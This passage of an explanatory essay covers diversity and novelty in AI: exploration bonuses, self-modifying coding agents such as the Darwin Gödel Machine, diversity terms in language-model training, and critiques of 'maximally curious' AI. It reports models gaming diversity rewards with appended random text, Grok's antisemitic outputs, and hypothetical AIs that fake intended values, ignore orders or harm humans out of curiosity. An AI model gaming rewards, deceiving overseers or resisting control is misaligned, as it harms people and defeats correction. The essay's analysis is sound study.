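- **Reward progress:** The bonus is the fall in prediction error, not the error itself. If the error in a corridor falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the agent earns 0.3. If the error for the television stays at 0.5, it earns nothing. But progress can be hard to measure when the errors fluctuate.
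- **Reward disagreement:** Several networks make the same prediction, and the bonus depends on how much they differ. After enough training, they should all predict the average of the static, so they agree even though they are all wrong.
- **Ignore what the agent can't affect:** The network predicts only features that depend on the agent's actions. This removes the bonus for an ordinary television, but may fail if the agent has a remote control that switches to a random channel.

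Researchers are still improving random network distillation. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution, which is meant to make the bonuses more consistent and easier to analyse as they shrink. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) replaces the single random target with many and changes the training so that the networks can keep learning as what counts as novel changes. Both changes mattered in its experiments.

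The 2026 paper also offers an explanation for why the original method still works well. The agent learns to predict how much novelty each choice will eventually lead to, so it can cross several familiar rooms to reach an unexplored one, even if those rooms earn almost no bonus.

### Archives of programs since 2025

Newer systems combine evolutionary search with language models, which propose changes to programs in place of random mutations. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models edit programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's store of programs draws on MAP-Elites and on "islands" (groups that evolve mostly separately), but that Google DeepMind has published few details. OpenEvolve, a similar open-source system, gives each island its own MAP-Elites grid.

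*RankEvolve* (2026) uses a similar design to find better methods for retrieving documents. It groups programs by length and by how much their text differs from the rest of the population, so a very unusual program competes only with programs that are about as unusual and as long. The paper argues that always modifying the best program would soon stop progress.

The archive in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) also records programs that failed. Each island receives some of the best programs from neighbouring islands, and the language model decides whether to use them. *LEVI* (2026) introduces diversity before the search begins by asking the language model for several programs with different structures. A search that starts from a single program may use much of its budget moving away from that program's basic approach.

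*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to AI agents that rewrite their own code. The system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it selects agents from the archive, and each agent changes its own code. A new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it performs worse than its parent.

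The chance of selecting an agent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 ÷ (1 + *n*)

Here *a* is the share of test tasks the agent solves, and *n* is the number of working children it has produced. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.1. An agent that solves 30% and has none has a weight of about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to select the weaker agent.

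Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it multiplies the value of performance, so it works more like a discount on repeated use of the same parent. It doesn't account for similarity between agents, so two almost identical agents would both receive full weight if neither had any descendants.

### Removing the diversity component

Zhang and colleagues tested two versions with less exploration. The table shows the share of tasks solved on two sets of coding problems after 80 rounds.

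| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive almost eliminated the improvement, but it also prevented the system from going back after a bad change. The version that always modifies the best agent can still go back, so it is a better test of whether weaker agents are worth using. It improved considerably, but less than the full system. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap unless the other version's results vary much more.

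Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench scored lower than their parents. The system kept them and continued to build on them, and their descendants later outperformed every earlier agent.

*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting agents also change the procedure they use to improve themselves. In one task, the agents predict whether a conference accepted a research paper. In another, they write reward functions for training a simulated robot. Over five runs, the median score on the first task was 0.710 with an archive of earlier agents and 0.0 without it. On the second, it was 0.372 with the archive and 0.116 without it.

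The score of 0.0 exaggerates the difference in ability, because the starting agent also scored 0.0 just for giving its answers in the wrong format. As in the earlier system, removing the archive also meant that every new version replaced the last, even if the new one was worse.

Other tests provide weaker evidence. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that it needed MAP-Elites, among other components, to beat AlphaEvolve's published results. *ParEVO* (2026), which searches for fast programs that run on many processors at once, includes a version without the MAP-Elites archive. It reports that the archive helped find solutions that simpler versions missed. But the complete system also uses a specially trained language model, so its advantage over the versions with an ordinary model could come from the archive or from the training.

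Maintaining diversity does not guarantee good results. *CodeEvolve* also compares three systems that each have a way to maintain diversity, using the same language model and budget. One problem was to fit 32 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. The average sums over three runs were 2.53 for ShinkaEvolve, 2.85 for OpenEvolve and 2.94 for CodeEvolve.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, question whether such complex systems are necessary. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. The first method samples many separate programs from a language model and keeps the best. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second prompts the model for new programs using randomly selected earlier ones that ran successfully, whatever their scores.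 It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so luck may have affected some of the results. The simple methods also produce some variety, since separate attempts can't all get stuck improving the same program. The comparison therefore casts more doubt on the value of an elaborate archive than on the value of variety.

Gideoni and colleagues also found that searches can select designs partly because they scored well by luck. They tested systems that design sequences of language-model calls for solving competition mathematics problems, and the winning designs did worse when the researchers evaluated them again. An archive that keeps the highest score in each cell could have the same problem in every cell.

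Changing the problem sometimes improved results more than changing the search method. On one of the nine problems, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved the previous best result from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to allow a wider range of solutions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. None of the three could have made that change, because each searches only within the problem its designers give it.

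## Diversity terms in the training of language models

Evolutionary systems that use language models depend on how varied the models' suggestions are. Training usually makes a model's answers better but less varied, and researchers have tried to restore the variety by adding diversity terms to the training objective.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The relevant population is the set of answers it gives when many people ask the same question. If the model always gave the same answer, this population would be a monoculture.

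### Why training on ratings narrows the answers

Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it to earn a high reward. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. For maths problems, an automatic check can give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model can earn the highest expected reward by always giving the highest-scoring answer. If several answers tie, a mixture earns no more than any one of them, just as the total view gives no extra credit for mixing equally good kinds of life.

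Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which they call the reference model:

objective = expected reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure Livermore suggested for comparing lives, and β is the weight of the penalty. Under this objective, the ideal probability of an answer *y* is proportional to

π_ref(*y*) × exp(R(*y*) ÷ β)

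where π_ref(*y*) is its probability under the reference model and R(*y*) is its reward. No answer that was possible before training becomes completely impossible, but GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the result can still be very narrow. Suppose two answers were equally likely before training and one earns 0.1 more reward. With β at 0.001, a common setting, the better answer becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

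Rewarding correct solutions equally doesn't restore variety either. If the reference model gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, the ideal trained model does too, whatever the value of β.

The ratings can add their own bias because, according to *Verbalized Sampling*, people who rate answers systematically favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that raters do this even when the answers are equally correct, and that collecting more ratings does not remove the bias. However, it also finds that some models produce output that is more varied than the data they are supposed to match.

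Training examples also affect output diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows the open Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. Models trained to reason step by step lost more diversity while learning to imitate worked examples, whereas ordinary chat models lost more during preference training. Suppressing the written reasoning did not restore the diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and men named Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data.

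*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which every option should have been equally likely and found that models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more ordinary requests in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended queries that people had sent to a chatbot, chose 100 of them, and sampled 50 answers per query from each model, with 25 models in the main results. They then used another model to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were.

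In 79% of model-query pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

Jiang and colleagues also asked 25 people to rate each of 750 answers. Reward models agreed less with the average human rating when the answers were similar in quality. If a reward model gives different scores to two equally good answers, training can greatly exaggerate the difference.

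A high similarity score is hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated prompts have similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but they differ in topic as well as in ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compares answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect remains but is smaller than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

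Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% included a river. People might favour the river too, since the comparison is ancient, but neither study has a usable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

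### Entropy bonuses

The simplest remedy is to reward randomness directly:

objective = expected reward + α × H, where H = −Σ π(*v*) log π(*v*)

Here π(*v*) is the probability that the model writes the token *v* next (a token is a word or part of a word), and H is the entropy of its choice. H is zero if the model is certain to write one token and highest if all tokens are equally likely. The bonus is additive and does not depend on quality.

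The ordinary KL penalty already includes an entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that subtracting the KL divergence is the same as adding the entropy H of the model being trained and a second term that favours text the reference model was likely to write.

An entropy bonus works well for many simpler tasks in reinforcement learning, but *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that it brings little gain for language models. *TRE* (2026) attributes this to the number of tokens these models choose from at each step, about 150,000, most of which make no sense in context. The bonus shifts some probability to all of these nonsensical tokens, and the risk of choosing one grows with the length of the answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, an answer of 1,000 tokens has about a 63% chance of containing at least one nonsensical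 token.

The weight α is also hard to set. In an experiment in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), randomness did not explode at a weight of 0.001, but at 0.005 it did so within 40 training steps. More recent methods restrict the bonus to plausible tokens, adjust its weight during training or, as in *PAEC* (2026), vary it by position in the answer.

### Choosing rare but good answers

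Diverse Preference Optimization, or DivPO, changes which examples the model learns from. Standard preference training shows the model a pair of answers and teaches it to favour the one with the higher reward. DivPO selects the pair differently:

1. Sample many answers to a prompt and score each with a reward model.
2. Put answers close to the highest score in a "chosen" group and answers close to the lowest in a "rejected" group. A setting, ρ, determines how close they must be.
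3. Take the most unusual answer from the chosen group, *y*_c, and the most common from the rejected group, *y*_r.
4. Train the model to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(*y*_c) ÷ π_ref(*y*_c)] − β log[π(*y*_r) ÷ π_ref(*y*_r)])

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely, and the rejected answer less likely, relative to the reference model.

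DivPO uses a quality threshold to determine which answers qualify, much like a welfare floor, and then chooses among them by diversity. It doesn't add or multiply quality and diversity. If scores range from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, an unusual answer with a score of 7 can be chosen over a common one with a score of 10, but an answer with a score of 6 can't.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO by asking a model to invent people with a first name, a birthplace and a job. They measured diversity as the number of different values divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three attributes. The original model scored 24% and named more than a tenth of its people Astrid. Standard preference training reduced the score to 9%, while the best version of DivPO raised it to 54%. The average quality score hardly changed.

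In a test with full stories, more variety eventually reduced quality. With ρ at 10%, the stories scored 0.1625 for quality, slightly above the original model's 0.1609, but used fewer distinct words. With ρ at 50%, they used about 20% more distinct words than the original model's stories, but quality fell to 0.1528.

### Adding or multiplying

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply the two scores in a method named Darling:

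reward = quality × diversity

One method trains a classifier to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose a model gives four answers to an algebra problem. A and B use the same correct method, C uses a different correct method, and D uses an unusual method and gets the wrong result.

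| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Quality + diversity | Quality + 6 × diversity | Quality × diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 5 | 0.67 |
| B (correct, same method) | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 5 | 0.67 |
| C (correct, different method) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| D (wrong, unusual) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.58 | 5.75 | 0.58 |

When diversity has a weight of 1, the sum ranks the wrong answer, D, last. At any weight above 4.5, D scores above average, so training makes it more likely. At a weight of 6, training also makes the correct answers A and B less likely. Multiplying the terms instead of adding them gives D a score of zero.

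The required weight of 4.5 depends on the scale of the quality scores. If a reward model separated right answers from wrong ones by only 0.2 points, any weight above 0.9 would be enough. If all the answers to a hard problem were wrong, an additive term with any positive weight would reward the most unusual mistake, whereas the product would give every answer a score of zero.

Multiplication protects against wrong answers only if their quality scores are low enough. If the reward model gave the correct answers 0.9 and D 0.8, the products would be 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and D would again be above average. Negative quality scores would also make a common bad answer score better than an equally bad unusual one. Similarly, a repetition discount makes common suffering score better than equally bad unusual suffering.

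An additive term can also be safe if only good answers receive it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, use

reward = correctness + λ × diversity, with the second term only for correct answers

Giving the diversity bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, sharply reduced accuracy and made the answers extremely long, since longer answers could differ more easily. A penalty for length shortened the answers but did not restore accuracy.

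GX-Chen and colleagues also give a bonus only to answers above a quality threshold. They replace the reward of each such answer *y* with the reward of a common good answer *z*, then add a bonus of β × log(π_ref(*z*) ÷ π_ref(*y*)). This exactly cancels the reference model's preference for common answers. If one correct solution was 15 times as likely as another under the reference model, the ideal trained model gives both equally often.

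*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by that outcome's probability. Probabilities should then become proportional to rewards, so an answer worth 1 point appears twice as often as one worth 0.5, and an answer worth 0 disappears.

### Gains in both quality and diversity

Li and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several ways. For each resulting model, the table shows how often another language model preferred its answers in AlpacaEval and how many distinct answers it gave on average in a test of variety.

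| Training | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| Quality + diversity | 53.2% | 5.23 |
| Quality × diversity (Darling) | 55.2% | 5.49 |

Darling improved both measures, and a larger model with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern. After Li and colleagues put the scores on the same scale, adding them worked almost as well as multiplying them.

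Part of Darling's improvement in quality comes from dropping a step that can amplify noise by dividing rewards by their spread within each group. Without that step, training on quality alone reached a win rate of 52.6%, so rewarding diversity accounts for less than 3 of the 6 points gained. It accounts for nearly all of the gain in variety, because training on quality alone still gave only 2.28 distinct answers.

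The results in mathematics are harder to attribute to a judge's taste, since each problem has a correct answer. For a model with 4 billion parameters, Darling raised average accuracy on a single attempt from 23.4% to 26.9%, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 128 attempts from 53.4% to 61.0%. Hu and colleagues also found gains in both measures. Their best version raised average accuracy on six maths tests to 43.1%, from 40.7% under a standard method.

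Variety can improve accuracy because a model that tries several methods during training is more likely to find one that works on a hard problem. This does not help on every task. On one set of difficult general prompts, Darling won 31.1% of comparisons and training on quality alone won 33.9%, although the margins of error overlap.

### The Vendi Score and superficial variation

Researchers often measure the variety of a set of answers with the Vendi Score, which *The Vendi Score* (2022) adapts from ecology. Like the indices used for species, it gives an effective number of different items:

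1. Compare every pair of answers and put their similarities, from 0 to 1, in a table.
2. Divide every entry by the number of answers, *n*.
3. Find the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which show how the variation is spread over independent directions. They add up to 1.
4. Calculate exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score is 1 if all the answers are identical and *n* if they have nothing in common. Two answers with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of about 1.75.

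Like the other similarity-based measures, the Vendi Score depends on how the researcher defines similarity. Suppose four answers solve a problem in the same way but use different words. If a measure based on wording gives every pair a similarity of 0.2, the Vendi Score is 3.8. If a measure based on the method gives every pair 0.95, the score is 1.2. A model rewarded for the wording-based score could increase its reward by rephrasing one solution, without finding any new ones.

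Li and colleagues also tried replacing their classifier with a reward based on a count of unusual four-word sequences. In maths, the model often switched languages or commented on how hard the problem was, and it was slightly less accurate on a single attempt than a model trained on quality alone. On general prompts, the same reward kept quality high, but the model produced only 3.59 distinct answers, compared with 5.49 when trained with the classifier.

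Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, add a diversity term based on embeddings:

objective = total quality + α × log det(L) − β × KL

L is a table of similarities between answers, and its determinant, det(L), is larger when the answers point in more independent directions. For two answers with similarity *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*², so it falls from 0.99 to 0.19 as *s* rises from 0.1 to 0.9. With average distance instead of the determinant, a model that recommended cities to visit mostly named two, which fits the earlier finding that average distance favours copies of a few extremes. With the determinant, the model named a much wider range of cities.

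Embeddings didn't prevent superficial variation, however. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on maths and rewarded only correct final answers and diversity, it added random text after correct answers, which made them look different. They therefore used a reward model to score the whole response.

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) distinguishes differences in wording from differences in mathematical approach, and notes that most diversity-aware training methods rely on probabilities, embeddings or overlapping tokens. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) used the Vendi Score to measure the diversity of training data with up to 64 problem-solving strategies per question. The best models tended to be trained on data with higher scores, but a higher score did not always lead to better performance.

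Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar gap when they changed only the prompt. Asking models to write as a poet known for startling images raised the effective rank of the answers, a measure closely related to the Vendi Score, from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a difference that could be due to chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the share they couldn't classify roughly doubled.

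## Proposals to give AI systems novelty-seeking values

A diversity term in training changes how varied a model's answers are. Some people go further and propose that a powerful AI should itself seek novelty in the world. They expect curiosity to lead it towards science and art, or to give it a reason to keep humanity around.

### Curiosity as compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber set out a formal theory of curiosity in papers from 2008 and 2010. His agent stores everything it has observed in compressed form. If it understands a pattern, it can store a short rule instead of every detail. It earns a reward when it learns something that lets it compress its past observations further:

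reward = L_before(*h*) − L_after(*h*)

Here *h* is the agent's history of observations, and L is the number of bits the agent needs to store that history, before and after learning. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Observations | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stopped clock | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Television static | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Falling stones, before and after discovering a law of gravity | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
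| Encrypted zeros, before and after seeing the key | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for learning to compress its observations better. Such an agent ignores a clock once it has nothing left to learn about it. It also ignores static, because no amount of learning makes static easier to compress, whereas static can trap an agent rewarded for prediction errors. Discovering a law of nature earns a large reward, and Schmidhuber thought the same drive could explain art, music and jokes.

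Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the agent could earn more reward from artificial puzzles. It could build a device that picks a secret key, encrypts a long string of zeros and displays the result, which looks like static. When the device reveals the key, the agent can replace a million bits with the key and a short note that the message was all zeros. The device then picks a new key, and the agent earns the reward again.

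The trick still works if the agent knows how the device operates, because the agent can't compress the next message until it sees the next key. The device can produce keys for as long as it has power, while laws of nature are hard to find. An agent too weak to build such a device would have to learn from its surroundings, so its designers might see only the scientific curiosity they had hoped for.

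### A maximally curious AI

In 2023, Elon Musk planned for his new company, xAI, to build a "maximally curious" AI that would try to understand the universe. He hoped it would be "pro-humanity" because, he said, humanity is much more interesting than its absence. He added that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars (quoted in Scott Alexander, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

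Musk preferred giving an AI novelty-seeking values to programming morality into it, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried about the "Waluigi effect", the idea that teaching an AI a goal makes it easy for the AI to flip to the opposite goal. Alexander sees little evidence for this effect. He adds that if it were real, it would also threaten Musk's plan, by producing an AI that preferred boring moon dust to interesting cities.

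Alexander sympathizes with Musk's aim but thinks a maximally curious AI would be dangerous. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and their research usually harms the flies. The AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Musk's objective has no term for welfare, so it doesn't rule out conditions that are interesting to study but bad to live through.

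Even an AI that found human happiness interesting might not stay interested. Alexander notes that scientists have built colonies of very happy rats, learned what happened, and gone back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. An AI might also learn with fewer resources by dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest in little detail. After a thousand years of studying humans, it might prefer intelligent lizard-people.

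Comparing Earth with Mars shows at most that humans are more interesting than an empty planet. An AI with limited resources would also compare humans with everything else it could make from the same matter. Suppose the first century of watching human civilization yields 100 units of knowledge and each later century yields half as much as the one before. If a particle accelerator built from the same resources would yield 10 units a century, the AI would replace humanity after four centuries, because a fifth century of watching humans would yield only 6.25. In this example, the AI values people less as what it learns from them becomes repetitive, regardless of how well they live.

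A novelty-seeking AI might seem safer if it were curious about how free people choose to live, since it couldn't learn that from people kept in tanks. But its interest could still fade, and it would have no reason to prevent a famine unless doing so made people more interesting.

### Training an AI to be curious

Alexander also doubts that anyone could give an AI the intended kind of curiosity. Developers can reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. Suppose an AI finds lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. It might have learned any of these goals:

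- **Know where every atom in the solar system is.** A powerful AI could achieve this by emptying the solar system, since it would then know everything about what was left.
- **Understand everything that exists now.** The AI might stop people from having children, who would make the world more complicated without satisfying any existing curiosity.
- **Seek complexity, as information theory defines it.** By that measure, people score higher than moon rocks, but random noise scores higher still.

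He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "superstimulus", something that scores extremely well but that people would find very boring. Yudkowsky's encrypted zeros are a superstimulus for compression progress.

Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious, then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI whose basic goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey. He considers understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan for keeping the AI safe.

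xAI describes its mission as advancing "our collective understanding of the universe". Its best-known difficulties since 2023 have involved the other half of Musk's original proposal, that the AI should be "maximally truth-seeking". In 2025, the company instructed its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations.

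*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), recounts the episode. Musk complained that the cause was the underlying model rather than its instructions, and that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". He planned to train new versions on data that excluded the material he blamed. xAI also told Grok not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said about controversial topics.

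Yudkowsky and Soares take the episode as evidence that nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI. It does show that a short instruction can have unintended effects, but it is weak evidence of how a maximally curious AI would behave, because Grok is a chatbot that xAI also trained to please its users. Their other objection, which doesn't depend on Grok, is that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would kill us, because happy, free humans are not an efficient means of producing truths.

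### A mind without boredom

An AI that doesn't value novelty could also produce a terrible future. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, our desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time.

Adding the feeling of novelty would not be enough. Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that cares about enjoyable feelings but not about what they refer to, so it constantly feels that it is making a great discovery although it discovers nothing. In a third example, an AI makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them. A maximally curious AI could create this future, since its curiosity would not require anyone to be conscious.

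An intelligent agent has to try new things to find out what works, but Yudkowsky argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that this need not lead it to develop anything like boredom, because exploring for the sake of a goal eventually stops being worthwhile. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can make 100 a day, or spend a day on research that raises its daily output by 1. With 1,000 days left, the machine gives up 100 paperclips to do the research and gains almost 1,000. With 50 days left, it would gain fewer than 50, so it keeps using the best method it has.

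A machine with an endless future might do research for far longer, but only while it expected to find worthwhile improvements. Humans differ because evolution gave us a desire for novelty that no longer depends on whether the novelty is useful. Yudkowsky concludes that most possible minds would lack this desire, so an AI would have it only if its design or training put it there.

### Grace's reply

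Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that leaving out boredom might ruin the future, but doubts that AI systems will make that kind of mistake. Removing a whole component is a much larger change than getting it slightly wrong. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. Similarly, a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but an AI that learned values from large amounts of data probably wouldn't.

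Grace adds that people's values already differ and that a future shaped by somebody else's values need not be a disaster, so an AI whose errors were no larger than those differences might be acceptable. She says she can't think of a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. But she recognizes that her argument fails if training produces an AI that only pretends to have the intended values, since its real goals could be almost anything.

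Boredom may be the kind of example Grace could not think of. *In Praise of Boredom* imagines aliens who stop being bored if the pixels in a video game change shade. They value novelty, as we do, but they count fewer things as the same, so most of their civilization looks to us like endless repetition. A small error in how an AI measures similarity could therefore lead to almost the same future as giving it no sense of boredom at all.

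Experiments with language models give some support to both sides. Rewarding unusual word sequences taught a model superficial tricks, whereas using a classifier trained to recognize differences in meaning led to more meaningful variety. A measure of variety learned from examples can therefore be better than a simple formula, as Grace would expect.

The analogy with faces is limited, however, because an image generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimizer searches for whatever scores highest. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a neural network, the result can be patterns of noise. Similarly, an AI that recognized ordinary variety well might still misjudge the extreme cases an optimizer would find. Grace suspects that future systems may not optimize so strongly, in which case these errors would matter less.

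### Which kinds of newness are worth having

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a character named Peer lives inside a computer, where software gives him a new all-consuming interest at random intervals. One is carving table legs, and he makes many thousands. Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* (2008) calls the passage horrifying, though Yudkowsky could imagine carving one leg if it taught him something that wasn't obvious.

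On his account, an activity is novel if it teaches new insights. The ten-thousandth table leg may have a shape that nobody has carved before, but it teaches almost nothing. The encrypted zeros also teach almost nothing, because each key, though new information, helps the agent understand only one message.

Learning also uses up novelty, because nobody can have the same insight twice. Someone who learns quickly will see more problems as versions of ones they have already solved. Yudkowsky suggests that people could keep finding new challenges by becoming more intelligent, since a more intelligent mind can understand far more possible insights.

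He points to the Busy Beaver numbers to show that the supply need never run out. Each is the longest time that any program of a given size can run before stopping, excluding programs that never stop. No single method can calculate them all, so there is always more to discover. It is less clear whether the discoveries would be worth having. A commenter on *Complex Novelty* couldn't see why solving yet another irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than making another table leg, and doubted that the universe contains enough natural problems to satisfy everyone.

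*In Praise of Boredom* adds that some repetition is harmless, since nobody wants to get bored with breathing or with changing their beliefs in response to evidence. Yudkowsky proposes seeking novelty at intermediate levels, such as a new chess game or scientific theory, rather than in the basic processes that make them possible. He illustrates the danger of choosing the wrong level with a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game until it sees its own program and realizes it has been running the same procedure all along.

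Another commenter objected that Yudkowsky was describing his own taste. Many people happily win the same way year after year, and they may want novelties such as a new car or a promotion mostly for status. Someone else pointed out that some people enjoy playing *Mario Kart* thousands of times. An AI that forced them to play ever more complex games would waste resources and make them less happy.

The definition also creates a problem for Musk's proposal. Yudkowsky suggests that aliens who were bored more easily than we are might study one day of one human life and never look at the rest of us. A superintelligent AI might lose interest in the same way, because the faster it learned from people, the more alike they would seem. After studying one life, it could find nothing new in billions of others that seem different to us.

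### A narrow target

In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill uses the value of variety to revive part of Yudkowsky's argument. He cites Grace's response that it doesn't seem hard to specify something much better than one experience repeated forever. MacAskill is concerned with how close such a future would come to the best possible one.

On the total view, a civilization that fills the universe with copies of a life 99% as good as the best achieves 99% of the possible value, if the two types of life require the same resources. Near-best outcomes are much harder to reach on the Saturation View. Suppose the space of types has a thousand equally valuable regions, and lives inspired by human life cover ten of them. Those lives can't achieve more than 1% of the maximum value, however joyful and varied they are.

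This kind of fragility is less severe than Yudkowsky's. A civilization that fills every region except one loses only a thousandth of the possible value, whereas in Yudkowsky's argument, one that leaves out boredom loses almost everything. MacAskill and Grace can therefore both be right, since a wonderful future might be easy to specify even if a nearly perfect one is very hard to specify.

The target is narrow only for a civilization with enormous resources. If additional lives in a region lose much of their value only after about a trillion, a civilization that can create five trillion lives loses little by keeping to the ten human regions, but one that can create a thousand trillion loses a great deal. The inference also depends on how theorists divide up the space. If they counted strange minds as only slightly different from ours, human lives would cover a larger share of it.

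An AI that followed the Saturation View would have a reason to make human lives good, which curiosity alone would not give it. But once enough humans existed, it might prefer creating equally happy lizard-people over creating more humans.

### Variety as a public good

People who all value variety may still need to coordinate to achieve it, because variety resembles a public good. A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it, so each person has an incentive to leave the work to others. MacAskill suggests that variety could be a *moral* public good, one that people want because they think it makes the world better, whether or not it improves their own lives.

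Suppose ten groups can each choose how to live. Each group gives the best kind of life a score of 100 and any other kind 97. Every group also adds half a point for each additional kind of life anywhere in the world.

| Outcome | Groups living the best life | Groups living differently |
|---|---|---|
| All ten choose the best life | 100 | – |
| One group chooses differently | 100.5 | 97.5 |
| Nine groups each choose a different life | 104.5 | 101.5 |

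No group would change on its own, since it would lose 3 points and gain only half a point. Yet all ten groups prefer the last outcome to the first. They could agree to it, but the agreement would be hard to maintain, because any of the nine could raise its score from 101.5 to 104 by going back to the best life while the others kept their promises.

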